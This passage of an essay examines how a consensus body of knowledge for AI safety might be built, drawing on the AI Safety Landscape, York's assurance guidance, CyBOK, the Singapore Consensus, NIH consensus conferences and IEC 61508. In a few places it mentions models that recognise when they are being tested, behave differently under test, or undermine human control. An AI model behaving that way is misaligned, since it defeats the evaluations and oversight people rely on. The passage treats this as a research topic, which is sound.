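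This closely resembles the software engineering test, except that it refers to problems instead of projects. Reviewers of the software guide could at least compare a chapter with projects they had worked on. AI safety had no agreed list of problems, and the Landscape was partly meant to produce one. The organisers therefore needed a rough version of the Landscape before they could say what was generally accepted.

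At the second workshop, held at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, participants favoured an online, interactive knowledge base, though they weren't sure whether it should be a wiki. It might be a guide built around questions, and might later inform standards. Researchers, engineers, regulators, journalists and laypeople would each enter it by a different route and see a different view. The group also wanted to map different communities' terms onto one another, and to decide how to moderate the site and reward contributors.

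The categories caused more difficulty. Some of the suggestions were:

- Widen the top-level category to include other aspects of trustworthiness, or split it up, perhaps with ethics as a category of its own.
- Add policy and governance, which the first version lacked.
- Divide the foundations into theory on one side and context and risk assessment on the other.
- Find a place for system architecture, for monitoring systems while they run, and possibly for interactions between machines.

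The category a topic is placed in also determines who writes the chapter and which literature it cites. Participants asked whether they could build on an existing scheme, and the organisers had listed one from the AI company DeepMind that divides the field into specification, robustness and assurance. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes another workshop that used this division and put fairness under specification, which means defining a system's purpose. Machine learning researchers might then write the entry on our biased hiring tool. If ethics had its own category, ethicists would be more likely to write the entry, and they might question whether an employer should rank people by software at all.

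Participants also had to decide whether to include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Some problems expected with AGI, such as aligning a system with human values and explaining its decisions, have counterparts in existing systems, which was a reason to include it. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems would not appear in practice until much more powerful systems existed, so they were less relevant to engineers and regulators in the near term.

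The case for leaving AGI out depended on how soon those systems would arrive, and it has weakened. In 2020, a model that could recognise when it was being tested was mostly a subject for theorists. By 2025, Needham and colleagues were measuring how well commercial models could do this. An editor who included the subject in 2020 would have had almost no experiments to cite, but one who left it out as too remote would have needed to add it within five years.

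In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) treat a system's generality, its capability and people's control over it as quantities instead of sorting systems into specialised AI and AGI. An editor could then state the range of systems each entry covers and extend it as evidence comes in. This would require good measures of all three quantities, which the researchers proposed to define.

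At the end of the second workshop, people from more than a dozen organisations offered to help. The organisers promised a specification within a couple of months, covering the project's governance, the form of the product and a revised set of categories. The visible results are modest. *AI Safety Landscape* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) is a two-page paper from a conference on dependable systems. dblp's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (2020) lists a session named after the Landscape, with a paper by McDermid and Yan Jia.

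By February 2021 the initiative had become the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, or CLAIS. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, invited their workshop audience to join it. Mallah was its executive director that year, according to his staff biography, Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah*. A directory entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), gives the consortium's purpose as a "consensus-based knowledge base" and lists it as active, but nobody has updated the entry since October 2021. Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), in *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, opened the following year's workshop with much the same slides but did not mention the consortium. The knowledge base does not seem to have appeared.

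The pandemic probably hurt the Landscape, which relied mainly on face-to-face meetings, but its design was also demanding. The organisers wanted people to agree on the categories before anyone wrote much content, and they wanted the product to suit regulators as well as researchers. A research laboratory had to work full time to get the software engineering guide through a similar process, whereas the Landscape depended on people who met at conferences. The Landscape's openness did let people from the two communities work together without first accepting each other's definition of the field.

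### York's Body of Knowledge

McDermid also directed the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) at York, and spoke about the Landscape in Macao, as the University of York's *AI Safety 2019* (2019) records. In 2018 the programme began its own, much narrower Body of Knowledge, on robotic and autonomous systems. The programme had charity funding, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world safely* describes the Body of Knowledge as "a global knowledge bank".

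York's team started from barriers to assurance. In AAIP's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, assurance means justified confidence in a property, such as the safety of a vehicle. The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* lists 14 barriers, each a problem that people must solve for a particular system or industry. Otherwise, a safe system may stay out of use, an unsafe one may go into use, or accidents may turn the public against the technology. The team's early plan was to organise the Body of Knowledge around these barriers and sort its contents into problems, principles and practices.

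A care robot strong enough to lift a person out of bed, for example, is also strong enough to injure one. One problem is how to ensure that the robot doesn't hurt the people it touches, and how to justify confidence that it won't. A principle might be that the robot should never be able to press harder than a human body can bear, whatever its software commands. A practice might be to measure the robot's force on a dummy before using it with a patient.

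Other barriers apply to the same machine. If the robot stops halfway through a lift, a carer has to take over, and York asks how to ensure that someone in this position understands the situation well enough. If the manufacturer reuses an obstacle-avoidance system that worked in a factory, someone has to judge whether it is adequate in a hospital, where the people and layout are different.

The published version follows the course of a development project. AAIP (2020) released the first practical guidance in April 2020, using a structure of four parts and 67 areas, each with a definition and a description. The table below applies the four parts to the care robot. Its last column shows how many numbered headings had guidance listed in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge* in March 2025.

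| Part | A question for the care robot | Headings with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Defining required behaviour | What could go wrong during a lift, and in what kind of room? | 6 |
| Implementing a system that provides it | Do the training data include enough different bodies and beds? | 15 |
| Understanding and controlling deviations | What happens if a sensor misjudges where an arm is? | 4 |
| Gaining approval for operation | Which rules apply to a machine that lifts patients? | 2 |

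The programme's staff, its fellows and the teams on the 22 demonstrator projects it supported wrote the guidance. Anyone else could offer a contribution by email. Authors worked from shared definitions that were meant to stay stable, but they could redefine a word such as "hazard" if their industry used it differently. This let York proceed without the agreement on terminology that the Landscape's organisers were looking for.

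The programme reported 35 pieces of guidance in 2021. The number on each topic partly reflects which projects York supported. Human-machine interaction, for example, has eight entries from social care, manufacturing, aviation and other fields. The part on approval has guidance only on identifying the relevant rules and understanding what they require. A fixed structure makes such gaps easy to see, and York could publish each entry when it was ready instead of waiting for a complete draft.

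York gave up broad agreement in exchange. A small group chose the structure, and the authors often described methods from their own projects. Nobody polled the wider profession, whereas the IEEE Computer Society tried to. The Society's categories would also class an entry about one kind of factory robot as specialised knowledge, however good it was. York's Body of Knowledge is closer to a collection of worked guidance than to an account of what the whole field accepts, though such guidance may be what an engineer building a robot needs most.

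The car that misreads a sign fits York's structure well. An engineer can find guidance on setting and checking requirements for sensing, and on judging whether the training data are sufficient. None of the headings with guidance covers discrimination, so the hiring auditor would have to look elsewhere. The model tester would find entries on checking a learned model and on interpretability, but the four parts are written for a system with a defined job and an operating environment that can be described. A general-purpose model may have neither, and its developer cannot list all the jobs that users will give it.

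The programme has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. In March 2025 the Centre still offered the Body of Knowledge online, with a structure dating from July 2019. York's later work includes AMLAS, a process for assuring machine learning components.

### Entries for unsolved problems

York's barriers raise a difficulty that the software engineers mostly avoided by leaving research knowledge out of their guide. An AI safety guide that did the same could be quite short and would omit things practitioners badly need to know, such as that a model may behave differently while being tested.

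People can agree that a problem is unsolved while disagreeing about the solution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, sets out areas of broad agreement on what to research, and it came out of a conference attended by more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Doctors likewise learn which diseases they can't cure, and that knowledge guides treatment.

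Whether such an entry is useful depends largely on how the editor words it. One of York's questions is how engineers can show that training and test data cover the environment well enough to permit controlled use of a system. An examiner could not mark an answer to that question, because nobody knows the full answer. But the editor could instead state that no generally accepted method shows that a data set covers every situation a care robot will meet, so a good result on the test set is not enough to justify using the robot without other safeguards. A student can learn that, and a court could ask whether a manufacturer knew it. The statement can also pass the acceptance test, since it applies to most projects that use machine learning in the physical world and engineers may well agree that it is valuable.

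A good entry would then describe which partial methods exist, where they have failed, and what a practitioner should do in the meantime. The advice to practitioners is often the hardest part to write. York acknowledges that when a barrier is unsolved, regulators sometimes refuse approval because there is no solution and sometimes grant it because they have no grounds to refuse. An editor who recommended either course would be making policy, and engineers who agreed on the technical problem might well disagree about the policy.

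Entries on unsolved problems also date faster than most. In July 2026 York worded all 14 barriers as questions, although its guidance already dealt in part with simulation, training data and explanations. An engineer who consulted only the list could not tell which questions had partial answers. A software testing chapter can go unrevised for several years with little harm, but an outdated entry that calls a problem unsolved may lead engineers to overlook a method that already works.

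## What expert workshops can and cannot establish

An editor who wants to know what people in AI safety accept, and which problems they consider unsolved, could invite them to a workshop. Suppose 30 researchers spend two days discussing models that recognise when someone is testing them. They might agree to call this ability "evaluation awareness". They might agree that a guide to AI safety should include the topic, or that funders should pay for tests that models can't recognise. They might also agree that a particular test already solves the problem.

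A group can settle its vocabulary by agreeing on it. The choice of topics depends largely on what practitioners need to know, and the practitioners at a workshop are a good source on that. Research priorities depend partly on facts and partly on values, and agreement on them matters in itself when the people who agree will fund or carry out the research. But whether the test works depends on the models, so all 30 researchers could agree about it and still be wrong.

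The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that experts are fallible but more likely to be right than other people, and that agreement among them can make a conclusion more credible. Agreement adds more credibility when the experts reached their judgements separately. If 11 experts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy whoever answers first, all 11 will agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time.

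### How CyBOK chose its topics

The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, or CyBOK, is an unusually well-documented attempt to turn consultation into a list of topics. In February 2017, researchers from five British universities began work, with UK government funding, on a guide to cybersecurity similar to the software engineering guide. *Scope for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge* (Rashid, Danezis and colleagues, 2019) lists what the researchers drew on.

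| Source of topics | Amount | Academics | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 11, with 106 attendees | 55% | 45% |
| Online survey | 44 responses | 51% | 49% |
| Interviews with experts | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Position statements | 13 | 62% | 38% |
| Published texts, such as standards and textbook contents pages | 44 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The team had planned five workshops and added six more because so many people wanted to come. It advertised them on its website and through professional networks. All 11 took place in the UK, with about ten people at each. Some of the other sources came from outside the UK, including a paper exercise with 28 people at a conference in Vancouver.

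Workshop participants sorted possible knowledge areas using a supermarket metaphor. They put an area in the trolley if they thought the guide should include it, and on the shelf if it needed more discussion. Areas that interested them but did not necessarily belong in the guide went on "the shopper's heart", and anything out of scope went in the bin. In a second task, called "15 items or less" after the express checkout, they arranged the areas in the trolley into main areas and subtopics.

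The workshops produced 906 different terms, 660 of which appeared only once in the records. Some were precise, such as "botnets", and others were vague, such as "using stuff". The team merged terms that meant the same thing, using a list of equivalents that others could review. This left 483 terms, 339 of which (70%) still appeared only once.

This meant that the team could not build the guide's structure by counting mentions alone. Participants did not necessarily disagree about most of the field, since a group that put "malware" in its trolley might have seen no need to add "botnets", which are networks of computers that malware has taken over.

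The researchers instead drew the terms as a network. They highlighted each term according to how strongly participants had recommended it as a main area, and drew heavier lines between terms that participants had linked more strongly. They hid the weaker lines to look for clusters, then compared the clusters with the survey, the interviews, the position statements, and groups of topics that text-mining software had found in the 44 published texts. They ended up with 19 knowledge areas, including cryptography, network security, human factors, and law and regulation.

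The editors had to use their judgement to decide which terms were equivalent, which lines to hide and where one cluster ended and the next began. The clearest example is their treatment of hardware security and the security of cyber-physical systems, such as industrial control systems. Neither subject formed a large cluster in the workshop data, but the editors made each one a knowledge area because people in the survey and interviews expected both to become important within five years. The decision was reasonable, but it rested on a forecast by a fairly small group rather than on what the profession already accepted.

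The CyBOK team acknowledged in *Process*, its plan from June 2017, that the analysis would be "a mix of systematic and ad hoc processes". The team expected 10 to 15 knowledge areas at that point and ended up with 19, which suggests that the consultation changed its expectations. Rashid and colleagues also accepted that other ways of grouping the areas might be equally valid.

In September 2017 the team published the 19 areas for comment. In response, it refined the topics within them but did not add or remove any area. The unchanged list is only modest evidence that the wider field accepted the structure. The team had asked for concrete improvements and told people not to simply point out imperfections, so a critic who thought the whole scheme was wrong would have had to propose a better one.

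### From topics to chapters

The workshops did not decide what the chapters would say. The team assumed that the knowledge already existed in textbooks, papers and standards, and looked for specialists to summarise it. An editor for each knowledge area, normally one of the five members of the project's management board, listed ten candidate authors. The board ranked them, two groups of advisers commented on the ranking, and the editor approached the candidates in order. Authors needed strong publications, and the team also wanted them to "carry weight with the target community".

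An author began with an outline called a strawman and then wrote a full draft, the woodenman. A panel of about five international experts reviewed both. After the board approved the text, the team released it to the public as the tinman. The author's revision was the ironman, and the finished collection of chapters would be the steelman. The team borrowed these names from the US Defense Department's project to develop the Ada programming language.

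CyBOK's organisers planned to handle public comments the way software developers handle bug reports. The editor would remove duplicate and irrelevant comments, so that authors received only those they could and should act on. This saved authors a lot of work but gave the editor considerable power. The editor, who had also proposed the authors and chaired the expert panel, might be inclined to dismiss an objection to a chapter's whole approach as irrelevant.

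Consultation therefore determined which topics to include, while a few specialists determined the claims by working from the literature. This division of labour is sensible because a hundred people sorting topics can show that practitioners need to know about cryptography, but not that a particular cipher is secure. The organisers of the AI Safety Landscape had no comparable team to commission chapters, and anyone writing them would have found less settled literature to summarise.

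### The Singapore Consensus

Participants in the April 2025 conference behind the first Singapore Consensus included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, staff of government AI safety institutes, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight drafted the text by combining existing research agendas from companies, governments and academics. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times.

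The writers found that researchers defined the same terms in incompatible ways, so they wrote a glossary that applied only to their own document and said they did not consider its definitions better than anyone else's. People at a meeting can easily agree on vocabulary for their own use, and often that is all they need. Persuading people outside the meeting to adopt the same terms is much harder.

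A second meeting followed in May 2026, with over 100 participants from 13 countries. All eight members of the original committee stayed on and six people joined them. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus had three main areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse, was a subsection of the third. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) made resilience a fourth main area because incidents had become more common and prevention alone was not enough. It also gave priority to models whose weights anyone can download, and to models that recognise tests or undermine people's control.

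The new edition also has a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles for managing their risks. One of them, least privilege, is to give an agent no more access than its task requires. Programmers have long applied this principle to ordinary software. Other parts of the companion report, especially those on how groups of agents behave together, cover methods that researchers are still developing.

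The Singapore Consensus records research priorities, as Casper and Mindermann say, and they describe it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. It also contains factual claims, such as that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, but a participant could support research on downloadable models without accepting that estimate. The companion report comes closer to recording knowledge because it collects practices that developers already use, although, according to the report, the evidence for them varies considerably.

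Competing companies and rival countries had reasons not to agree on a research agenda, so the fact that they could is informative. But a broad list is easier to agree on. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* (Kosolosky and Van Bouwel, 2014) describes a table published by the scientist Peter Mitchell that showed growing support for the theory of chemiosmosis, which concerns how ions move between areas of high and low concentration. The version that everyone supported had so little content that even strong opponents of the theory could endorse it. The Singapore priorities are more specific than that, but they cover seven areas of policy, and a funder who could afford only one project would still find it hard to choose.

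### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, records knowledge. It reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on how to manage those risks, and it makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under its chair, Yoshua Bengio. An advisory panel, with one member each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, commented on the drafts. Companies and civil society groups also sent reviews. The writers decided which comments to act on.

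The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for writing the first edition. Writers must state clearly where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. The chair tries to reach consensus with the panel but has the final say over the text. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still described this option while work on the second edition was under way.

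The panel can therefore advise on the text but not block it, and publication does not show that every member agreed with every sentence. Bengio and colleagues say the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair. The report's credibility depends mainly on the evidence it cites and on how carefully the writers responded to criticism. Agreement among the nominees adds to that credibility, but readers can't tell how much.

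The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Someone auditing hiring software would find less relevant material in the newer edition. Experts who agree on the evidence within a given scope may still disagree about what the scope should be.

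Even a careful account of the evidence becomes outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The two figures use different standards of reliability, so they are not directly comparable, but a reader who relied on the first in November would have seriously underestimated what the models could do.

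### The Bielefeld workshop

Koch, Paaßen and Herbert organised a workshop at Bielefeld University's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research to find out why researchers disagree about the risks of AI. The participants came from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience, mathematics and social science. In *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, the organisers report a recurring concern that scientists do not even agree on what existing systems can do.

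The organisers offer a partial explanation. Some researchers focus on what AI can't do because they worry that people will rely on systems that aren't good enough, for example by replacing workers with them. Others focus on what AI can do because they worry that people will be unprepared for harm from powerful systems. Each group may then see mostly the evidence that bears on its own concern.

Participants agreed that most risks depend on how people use AI as well as on the technology, and that whether a system is conscious has little to do with how dangerous it is. The organisers also saw signs of agreement on a much more controversial point, that further massive scaling of models was inadvisable and that smaller, specialised models might be a better direction until there are convincing safety methods.

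The workshop mainly recorded disagreements and one suggested priority. The disagreements are useful to an editor because many claims about what a system can do are testable, and a good entry could include the test that would settle each one. The view on scaling is weaker evidence of what the field thinks, because several companies with staff at the Singapore meetings train very large models, and their employees might well have objected to it.

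### The criticism of consensus conferences

Medicine has much longer experience of such meetings. From 1977 to 2013 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, held conferences on disputed medical questions. McClimans's *Making Medical Knowledge*, a review of Solomon's book of the same name, explains that Congress was worried that doctors were not making good use of discoveries that taxpayers had funded. According to Jacoby's *Consensus Development at NIH*, the agency's director modelled the conferences on the Science Court, a proposed forum for judging scientific disputes. The National Academies' *Consensus Development at the NIH* records that the programme became a model for others in the United States and abroad.

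The panel worked somewhat like a jury. Its members were respected in their own fields but had no financial or career interest in the question. They listened to 20 to 30 experts, then wrote a statement answering five or six questions, such as which patients should receive a treatment. The meeting took about three days.

Solomon doubts that the conferences resolved scientific disputes. One problem is how participants were selected. The NIH chose panel members to limit commercial pressure, government pressure and loyalty to their own earlier research. Excluding people with a stake in the question also excluded many of those who knew most about it. In *Making Medical Knowledge*, another review of the book, Fins (2016) notes that the members were not equally well informed and did not all draw on the same sources.

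Different panels could also reach different conclusions. In 1983 a Danish conference on breast cancer departed from the NIH's 1977 conference by not recommending general screening by mammogram, even for women over 50. Both panels may have read the evidence correctly, since six years had passed and, as Solomon points out, countries with different resources or values may reasonably make different recommendations. But the difference suggests that a panel's conclusion can depend on more than the evidence, which matters for an international guide to AI safety.

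Solomon's second criticism is that panel members feel pressure to agree. They may keep doubts to themselves to preserve unity, which psychologists call groupthink, or give too little weight to a colleague's view because of prejudice. In a passage that Kosolosky and Van Bouwel quote, Solomon also lists the order of speakers, their rhetorical skill, the chair's style and lack of sleep as influences on the group. Solomon would rather collect experts' views separately and then combine them, or use a formal statistical analysis of the available studies. Collecting views separately could prevent cases like that of the 11 experts who all copy the first speaker.

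The third criticism is that panels usually reached agreement after the evidence was available. In 1994 an NIH panel endorsed antibiotics for patients whose stomach ulcers were linked to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. According to Solomon, the important trials were complete by then, and researchers and many leading doctors had accepted the treatment. Solomon also argues that a 2002 conference on hepatitis C repeated what the FDA had recommended a year earlier. In the programme's later years, panels received a systematic review of the evidence before they met. McClimans writes that this review essentially determined the result, because the panel could not responsibly go beyond it.

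Solomon concludes that the conferences mainly spread knowledge that doctors could trust. If so, the panel's agreement adds little to the evidence behind it, and an editor who cited both would be counting the same studies twice. A conference that is supposed to resolve a dispute fails if its panel agrees only after the dispute is settled, but this is much less of a problem for a body of knowledge, because its editors want to find out what people already accept.

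### Replies to Solomon

Kosolosky and Van Bouwel respond that Solomon examined only two of more than 150 conferences in detail and did not show they were typical. They also argue that both panels did more than repeat earlier findings. The 1994 panel advised against routinely treating infected people who had no ulcers and identified the studies doctors still needed. The 2002 panel asked which treatment for hepatitis C worked best, whereas FDA approval required only that a drug do better than a placebo.

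The second example is a little weaker than they suggest. The FDA had already approved the drug ribavirin for use with interferon, so on treatment the panel mainly added that one combination worked better than the others. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public*, a later article on the dispute, takes a position between the two sides.

Kosolosky and Van Bouwel support their reply by distinguishing accuracy from adequacy. A map of the Paris Metro distorts the distances between stations, but it is adequate for passengers because it shows them where to change trains. Conversely, a study can be accurate without answering a doctor's question. When doctors, patients and researchers meet, they can discover which questions the studies did not address.

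This is a good defence of using meetings to choose topics and set priorities. A nurse who uses a care robot might ask what to do when it stops halfway through a lift, a question its designers had not studied. But asking the question doesn't establish which procedure is safest. Solomon's criticism stands on that point, though there is little evidence on either side. Solomon noted in 2007 that nobody had checked whether the NIH's conclusions were more accurate than those reached by other methods.

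The National Academies offer a different defence, arguing that a conference can be useful even when the evidence is inadequate. Doctors may already use a treatment widely, and patients can't always wait for better trials. AI developers are in a similar position when they release a model that existing tests cannot fully assess. In such cases, the panel has to make clear how weak the evidence is. The NIH did this partly by giving meetings on less-studied questions a separate name, State-of-the-Science Conferences.

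In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Stegenga (2014) proposes that a conference combining evidence should consider all of it and bring people's assessments closer together. These aims can conflict, because panel members may find it harder to agree when the evidence is more varied, and may be tempted to leave out studies that make agreement difficult.

### Recorded dissent, anonymous rounds and open review

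Organisers can reduce these faults in several ways. Recording dissent helps most with the pressure to agree. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert pointed out that a group's members can openly agree to let a claim stand as the group's position even if some of them doubt it. In her view, the doubters should then be careful about disagreeing in public. John Beatty, who studied how experts set a maximum safe dose of radiation, warned that scientists sometimes hide disagreements in this way to protect their authority or because they think the public is better off hearing one answer.

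Beatty and Alfred Moore therefore proposed a stricter standard. The members should let the claim stand because of the quality of their discussion, and the minority should feel heard and treated as equals. The group can then publish the minority's view as a sign that its conclusion survived a serious challenge. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel object that this asks too much, because a minority may never be willing to give in.

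The footnotes that the UK government's rules allow are less demanding, because a panel member can use one to register a different view without conceding that the discussion was fair. Footnotes also help with the problem of timing, because readers can see from them that a question was still open when the experts met. A footnote is most useful if it states what evidence would change the dissenter's mind, so that a later editor can check whether that evidence has appeared.

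Anonymous rounds also deal with the pressure to agree, but earlier. In the Delphi method, experts answer a set of questions separately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. Nobody speaks first, and nobody knows which answer came from a famous professor or a possible employer. The Cybersecurity Assessment Tools project, for example, used this method to rate cybersecurity topics by importance, difficulty and how long they would stay relevant.

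The first round is the best evidence of what the experts think independently, because later answers also reflect the summary. Organisers should publish the results of each round so that, if opinions converge, readers can judge whether a good argument persuaded people or whether they moved towards the majority. Anonymity does not correct for a biased selection of experts, however. Thirty people who trained in the same laboratory may share a mistake even if they never see each other's answers.

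Open review is the main remedy for poor selection, because it lets people who were never invited object. It works only partly, since volunteers are not a representative sample, as the vote on the software engineering guide showed, and an editor can filter out unwelcome comments. Publishing each comment with its response makes such filtering easier to detect. If review continues after publication, it can also keep a late or outdated conclusion from becoming permanent. CyBOK's organisers planned for this by letting readers report problems in chapters that were already stable.

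No method of consultation can supply missing evidence. The 30 researchers discussing evaluation awareness could vote anonymously, publish their disagreements and invite comments from everyone in the field, but someone would still have to try the test on models. Beforehand, they could agree on which models to use and what result would count as failure. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel call such agreement on procedure a meta-consensus, and people who expect opposite results can reach it.

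## Whether following a safety standard is known to make systems safer

Air travel has become very safe, but engineers have argued for years about how much of the credit belongs to the detailed standards for aircraft software. Safety-critical engineering has similar standards for the software in trains, chemical plants and cars, which makes it the obvious field for an editor of an AI safety guide to borrow from. The editor might prefer methods that another field has already proved, because agreement among experts can't show that a method works.

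### How integrity levels work

IEC 61508 is an international standard for systems in which people's safety depends on programmable electronics. It dates from the late 1990s, and a second version came out in 2010. It covers most industries except aviation and medical equipment, according to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011). Before the standard, engineers mostly tried to find everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it. Under IEC 61508, they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

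Suppose software stops a metal-stamping press in a factory whenever a worker's hand breaks a beam of light. The engineers estimate how often and how badly people would get hurt if the software failed. They might conclude that a dangerous failure should happen no more than once in 5 million hours of operation. This target puts the system at safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2, which covers one failure per 1 to 10 million hours. There are four levels, each ten times as strict as the one below. SIL 1 starts at one failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 goes up to one per billion.

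The level determines which methods the standard recommends. *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (Fenton and Neil, 1998) describes a draft then numbered IEC 1508. At SIL 1, one independent person could confirm that the software met its requirements. At SIL 4, the draft "highly recommended" a separate organisation for this job, and at the levels in between, the choice depended on how new and complex the design was. The draft highly recommended formal specification (stating mathematically what the software must do) only at SIL 4. Developers could depart from a recommendation if they recorded their reasons and justified them to an assessor.

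For hardware, engineers can often estimate a failure rate from how quickly parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out but fails because of design mistakes, and Ladkin writes that nobody knows very well how to work out a rate for those. The committee therefore left acceptable failure rates for software out of the standard. The press software counts as SIL 2 because its developers used methods recommended for SIL 2, not because anyone has shown that it fails less than once in a million hours. Ladkin notes that some people would call this incoherent.

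### Consensus on the text, less on the methods

Ladkin writes that one could call IEC 61508 "a triumph of consensus-building in a notoriously fractious engineering discipline", or could equally say that it shows the drawbacks of standardising by consensus where little consensus exists.

Both readings have some support. After years of consultation, people from many industries agreed on a text and on the principle that riskier systems need more rigorous work. They agreed much less on what counts as rigorous. The standard recommends "formal methods" for the most critical software, but there are hundreds of these. Ladkin imagines a company that asks a summer intern to check its design with a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The intern is still learning the tool and will use the results for a university class. The company has in a sense used formal methods, but an assessor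 would have little reason to trust the results. Ladkin and colleagues listed 26 tasks for which engineers could already use formal methods routinely, so the committee could have been more specific.

Other committees made different choices. A British defence standard of the 1990s, DEF STAN 00-55, made formal methods compulsory. As Fenton and Neil point out, standards that differ this much can't all be equally effective. Holloway and Johnson write in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that if respected experts are asked how much confidence people should have in software because it meets a particular standard, some will probably answer "None at all" and others "Beyond a reasonable doubt".

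Many of these methods meet the software engineering guide's condition of wide use, but not its condition that people agree they work. The same disagreement would remain if an editor adopted them for AI safety.

### Requirements that nobody can check

Fenton and Neil came across more than 250 software engineering standards. They found no evidence that following any of them improved software at a reasonable cost. They were more worried that the wording of most standards would prevent anyone from finding out whether they worked. For example, the draft of IEC 1508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable". Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a program met this requirement. If researchers can't tell which companies followed a standard, they can't compare those companies' products with anyone else's.

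Fenton and Neil contrast the software safety standard DEF STAN 00-55 with the British safety standard for pushchairs. The pushchair standard has 28 requirements, all about the product, and an assessor can check each one objectively. Eleven concern how the finished pushchair performs, for example in a safety test. Of the 115 requirements in DEF STAN 00-55, 88 were about the development process, 13 were about people and tools, and 14 were about internal features of the product. None covered how safely or reliably the finished software behaved in use.

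Fenton and Neil suggest replacing vague requirements with ones that an assessor can check. For example, an independent reviewer with a computer science degree and five years' experience of technical editing could spend at least three hours on each module and rate its readability from 0 to 4. A module would need at least a 3 to pass. An assessor can confirm that this review took place. But the rating is still one person's opinion, and the procedure doesn't show that readable code is safer, as Fenton and Neil acknowledge.

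Fenton and Neil's criticism rests mainly on a close reading of the documents, along with a few studies of standards inside companies. This is good evidence that the requirements were unclear, but it doesn't show that the standards failed to improve safety, since even a vague requirement might prompt a programmer to tidy up confusing code. The comparison with pushchairs is also a little unfair. Pushchair designs change slowly, and engineers know how pushchairs injure children, so a committee can specify tests for the finished product. Fenton and Neil accept that specifying such tests is much harder for new kinds of software, and they still consider standards important. They were reviewing a draft, but Ladkin made the same complaint about the emphasis on process after the second version came out.

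### The unplanned experiment

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, concludes that "little is known" about whether software safety standards work. It reports on a workshop they organised in Newcastle in May 2014, which may have been the first on how to assess this. They call reliance on the standards an experiment because companies build software and only later find out whether it is safe. The experiment is unplanned because hardly anyone collects the data that would show whether the standard made a difference.

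The participants had several ideas of what it would mean for a standard to work. It might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe, or prevent particular mistakes that caused past accidents. It might make developers more competent, by teaching them or by keeping incompetent companies out of the market. It might also just give certifiers leverage. For our factory press, a vague standard might not improve the software but still let an inspector withhold a certificate until the manufacturer added a second light beam. Whether that standard "works" depends on the definition, and few standards committees have provided one that researchers could test.

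Some standards mainly address whether software meets its specification, which is not the same as whether it is safe. Graydon and Holloway describe designers who save money by putting an aircraft function into an unrelated unit with spare processing power. Even if the software met all its requirements, the crew might struggle to connect an error message with the problem they faced.

A direct test would compare accident rates for systems built with and without a standard, but serious accidents are rare, and companies often keep their defect records private. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, adds that safety also depends on the skill of the engineers, their managers and their tools, and that companies interpret the same standard differently. McDermid considers it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents.

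Researchers can still test parts of a standard. They could plant defects in a program and count how many inspectors find, though experienced professionals rarely have time to volunteer for such experiments. They could also check whether different assessors interpret a requirement the same way. McDermid proposes testing whether a standard's higher integrity levels reduce uncertainty about the software more than its lower ones do, and suspects that some standards, including a European one for railways, would fail. Such tests can reveal flaws in a standard, but passing them wouldn't show that it prevents accidents.

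### Three billion hours

It is hard enough to measure the failure rate of one very reliable system. Suppose that engineers run a program for T hours and see no failures. If the program fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of a clean run is e^(−λT). With 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out any rate that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. To find the highest rate they can't rule out, they solve:

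e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

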